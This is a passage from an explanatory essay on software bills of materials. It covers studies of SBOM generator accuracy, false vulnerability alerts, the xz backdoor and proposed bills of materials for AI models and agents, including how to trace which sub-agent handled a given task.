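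Manufacturers have reason to keep SBOMs private, because an attacker could search a public one for packages with known flaws as easily as the airline could. But the airline could see the list under a confidentiality agreement, so this risk is a stronger argument against publishing SBOMs than against sharing them with customers.

### How accurate the lists are

Developers rarely write SBOMs by hand. They run a program called a generator, which reads the project's files and looks for dependencies. Yu and colleagues ran four popular generators on 7,876 open-source projects in nine programming languages. They measured agreement with the Jaccard similarity, which divides the number of packages that both lists contain by the number that appear on either:

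J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

If one generator lists packages 1, 2 and 3 and another lists 2, 3 and 4, the lists share two of the four packages, so their similarity is 0.5. Most pairs of real lists had low similarity.

One reason was that developers often accept a range of versions, such as 1.2 to 2.0, and two of the generators silently dropped any package without an exact version. In the main file that Python projects use to declare dependencies, only 46% of entries specified an exact version. In a separate test on such files, Yu and colleagues compared the SBOMs with the packages that would be installed. Microsoft's generator found 73% of those packages, and the other three found 10% or less.

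Newer versions of the tools still disagree. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *A Large Scale Empirical Analysis on the Adherence Gap*, ran six generators on 3,287 projects in October 2024 and again a year later with the latest versions, producing 55,444 SBOMs in all. In the first round, average agreement between pairs of tools on a project's packages was 8% for C and C++, 13% for Java and 10% for Python. The gaps persisted in the second round, and new versions of a tool often disagreed with older ones. An investigator comparing two SBOMs from different years might therefore mistake a change in the generator for a change in the software.

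Prado, Boinot and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, looked for the causes. They used 2,050 JavaScript and 1,276 Rust projects with lockfiles, which record the exact version of every package that an installation adds. The lockfiles gave them a correct answer to compare each SBOM with:

| Generator | Share of JavaScript packages listed | Share of Rust packages listed |
|---|---|---|
| cdxgen | 98.7% | 99.3% |
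| Syft | 43.8% | 100% |
| Trivy | 32.7% | 83.9% |

Most of the missing JavaScript packages were development dependencies, such as testing tools, which customers usually don't run. Trivy leaves these out by default. Syft leaves them out of some projects and includes them in others, depending on which program the developers use to install packages. In one project, Syft listed all 2,249 packages needed to run the software and none of the 4,930 needed to develop it.

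Leaving out testing tools is defensible because CISA's 2026 text defines a dependency as a component that another one needs to operate, which seems to exclude them. Prado and colleagues want them included because attackers have used development tools to get into software before its release. They propose labelling each component with its purpose, so that a recipient can filter the list instead of guessing what the generator left out.

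The omission of the supplier field is harder to excuse. None of the three generators filled it in for any package, although it was one of the seven minimum fields in 2021. The information is often available, since Wang and colleagues found that Microsoft's generator supplied it for 79% of packages on average. In tracing, the supplier field gives an investigator someone to contact about a component.

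*A Reality Check on SBOM-based Vulnerability Management* (2025) also found that generators produce accurate and consistent SBOMs from lockfiles. But many projects have no lockfile, including 93% of the Python projects that Yu and colleagues collected. CISA's claim that recipients "can expect SBOM data to be accurate" is therefore too optimistic. CISA also argues that if a flawed component is not on the SBOM, the recipient should be able to conclude that the flaw does not affect them. Given the Syft and Trivy results above, that conclusion would often be unsafe for anyone interested in the whole development process.

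### What SBOMs cost and who uses them

Generating an SBOM takes little effort. Wang and colleagues made their 55,444 SBOMs with free, automated tools. Most of the work comes afterwards, when someone has to fill in missing suppliers, check the list and deal with the alerts it produces.

*A Reality Check* measured part of that work using a program that compared accurate SBOMs with databases of known flaws and raised an alert for each match. Of the alerts checked by hand, 92.0% were false, mainly because the software contained the flawed code but never called it. Checking which functions the software calls removed 61.9% of the false alerts. At these rates, 100 alerts would include 8 real ones and 92 false ones. After the extra check, about 35 false alerts would remain alongside the 8 real ones, provided that the check did not discard any real ones.

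Two programs can also report very different numbers of flaws. *Software Bill of Materials in Software Supply Chain Security* (2025), a review of the research, describes a comparison in which Trivy reported 309,022 flaws and Grype reported 43,553. A company using Trivy would have had about seven times as many reports to investigate, without knowing whether Grype had missed real flaws or Trivy had reported false ones.

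Evidence on how much work the US supplier attestations require is mostly opinion. OMB called them burdensome, but Lipner, who runs the software industry group SAFECode, disagreed in *Changing the Landscape for Software Security Attestation*. SAFECode's main concern was that the form covered only some of the government's recommended practices. Lipner argues that any organization with a mature security program would almost certainly meet the requirements anyway. That may be true of large software companies, but the argument doesn't apply to small suppliers with no such program.

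It is also unclear how many recipients use the files. Wang and colleagues cite a Linux Foundation survey in which 90% of 341 organizations were using SBOMs or planning to, but an organization that plans to produce SBOMs may not read the ones its suppliers send. CISA says organizations with SBOMs respond to new flaws much faster, which is plausible after Log4j, but its document gives no measurements.

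### Empty files, hidden components and a trusted attacker

A company can meet a formal SBOM requirement with a nearly useless file. The CycloneDX format has only two mandatory fields, the format's name and version, and neither describes the software. If a project has no lockfile, Syft and Trivy produce an SBOM that lists no components, and a program that checks only the format would accept it. Wang and colleagues call this an "illusion of completeness", since every generator they tested scored 100% on the mandatory fields.

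An empty file may be an honest mistake by a developer who never opened it, but someone who wants to hide a component can exploit the same weakness. Yu and colleagues showed that if a developer declares a dependency in an unusual but valid way, the installer adds the package but the generators silently skip it. They recommend that generators simulate a real installation instead of interpreting the project's files themselves.

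Others can alter an SBOM after its author has finished it. *Supply Chain Insecurity* (2024) found a security weakness in all four SBOM-reading programs it examined, and tested one with a file whose version numbers the researchers had changed. If someone changed the listed version of Log4j to a patched one, a program that trusted the file would raise no alert. The paper recommends that these programs require a digital signature. CISA's new signature field would help, but its minimum elements don't include checks of accuracy or completeness, so a company can correctly sign an SBOM that omits half the software's components.

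A recipient with a copy of the software can check its software bill of materials (SBOM) for omissions. IBM Research (2025) presented JBomAudit, a tool that compares the dependencies declared in a Java program's SBOM with those in its code. This kind of check does not work for software that the recipient can use only over the internet.

Even a complete and accurate SBOM would not have exposed the backdoor in xz, a compression package in many Linux systems. Someone using the name Jia Tan contributed to the project for about two years and became one of its maintainers. In early 2024, Jia Tan released versions 5.6.0 and 5.6.1 with hidden code that could let an attacker into affected computers. A Microsoft engineer found the backdoor in March while investigating slow logins. Until then, an accurate SBOM would have listed xz 5.6.1 with the right producer and hash, because the attacker's version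 was the official one.

Build provenance might have helped a little more. Part of the attack was in the released archive but not in the public source code, so checking that the archive was built only from that source could have revealed the difference. But Jia Tan could also change the source, and might have put the whole attack there if such checks had been routine. SBOMs became useful once the engineer published the discovery, because companies could then search for the two bad versions, as they had for Log4j.

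### Bills of materials for AI

An AI system contains ordinary software, so an ordinary SBOM still applies to it. The two main formats, CycloneDX and SPDX, have also added fields for AI. CycloneDX has treated models as components since 2023 and can include a model card, which summarizes a model's intended use, design and test results. SPDX added sections for AI and for datasets in 2024, including a field for how far a system can act without human involvement.

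The G7 countries' cybersecurity agencies published an outline in June 2025 and a detailed list of voluntary elements in May 2026. The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group's *Linee guida G7 12 maggio 2026 trasparenza componenti sistemi di IA* (2026) groups these elements under seven headings: the SBOM itself, the whole system, and the system's models, datasets, infrastructure, security measures and performance. In *Software bill of materials (SBOM) for artificial intelligence* (2026), France's cybersecurity agency, ANSSI, expects the guidance to change as the technology does.

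Thirteen of the elements describe a model. They include its name, version, producer, license and hash, and how its producer trained it. The description should also cover the model's lineage, including any earlier model the producer fine-tuned to make it. If Cursor had filled in that element for Composer 2, its customers would have known about Kimi from the start.

The hash is the only one of these elements that could tie an entry to a particular set of weights, and it is missing in the most common case, where whoever writes the SBOM has no access to the model file. Under the guidance, they should then list the hash as unknown. The booking agency would have to do this because it calls its model over the internet. It could still list "Fable 5" and link to Anthropic's system card, but it would be repeating the provider's description. Otsuka and colleagues similarly point out that model cards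 disclose information without proving that a deployed model matches it.

The G7 group pays little attention to agents. It mentions agents' communication protocols only as an example of what a description of the system's data flow might include. It considered adding an element for a system's autonomy but decided against it, partly because countries may deal with autonomy in other ways, such as safety requirements. CISA's July document adds no AI elements.

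Several researchers have proposed bills of materials for agents. *AgentFlow* (2026) argues that a bill of materials should show which agents can call which tools, what those tools can reach, and which safeguards protect high-impact actions. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) would add the agent's instructions, its starting memory and the tool servers it connects to, because these affect its behavior. The survey presents this as a concept, with no agreed standard and no working tool.

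Dutta and Moharir built a prototype, AgentRiskBOM, that records an agent's model, tools, permissions and credentials, which actions need human approval, whether the agent can delegate, and what it logs. They filled it in for 13 open-source agents. By their count, it covers 14 of 16 relevant capabilities, compared with 1 for an ordinary SBOM and 1.5 for an AI SBOM. This result was to be expected, since they designed both AgentRiskBOM and the test.

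In a more practical test, Dutta and Moharir made 33 changes to the agent setups in their files, such as adding a tool, removing an approval step or turning off logging, and their software identified the type of change every time. The format also stores hashes of an agent's instructions, which could help investigators date a change such as the one to MJ Rathbun's "soul" file.

### Agents that choose their sub-agents while running

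A food company knows its ingredients before it prints the label, but an agent may not know which other agents it will use until it has started the task. Suppose the traveler's agent can choose among 20 booking agencies, and each agency can contact any of five airlines. A bill of materials could list all 25 companies, but the list would be the same whichever of the 100 possible chains the agent used. If the traveler got the wrong ticket, she could learn from the list only which companies might have been involved.

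The list could still help if the logs were missing. An investigator could rule out every agency not on it, provided that the list was complete and the agent could use only the agencies on it. If the agent can search the internet for an agency it has never dealt with, its operator cannot list the agencies in advance. The operator could record only the rule for choosing one, for example that the agency must appear in a certain directory.

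*SBOMs into Agentic AIBOMs* (2026) proposes software that monitors a system while it runs and updates the list when the system loads something new. If the software also tracked sub-agents, it could add an unfamiliar agency as soon as the traveler's agent contacted it. But a list of components doesn't show which component handled which task. If the agent makes 1,000 bookings in a day through all 20 agencies, the list will contain all 20, and an investigator still won't know which one handled the trip to Denver.

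The same problem arises with models. If an operator lists both Fable and its fallback, Opus, the list will not show which of them wrote the request for a business-class seat. The list could also go out of date even if the operator changes nothing, since Anthropic can change the default fallback.

Most sub-agents also belong to other companies. CISA allows one SBOM to link to another, as long as the recipient can open both. The company hosting the traveler's agent could link to the agency's SBOM, and the agency could link to the airline's, but any of them could refuse to share. CISA also warns that cloud software changes so often that sending a new SBOM each time might overwhelm the sender and the recipient. Operators may change an agent's instructions or model even more often than its code.

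A run-time record is therefore the only one of these documents that can identify the sub-agent in a particular task. A bill of materials becomes more useful if it is linked to that record. Each agent could add the hash of its current bill of materials to every action record. An investigator could then use the booking to find the agency's agent, and the hash to find the packages, instructions and listed models it had at the time. If someone later discovered a flaw in a package or a model, the agency could also find every past booking that the flaw might have affected.

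A typical hash is 32 bytes, so adding one to each record would use almost no extra storage. The agency would also have to keep its old bills of materials for as long as customers can bring claims.
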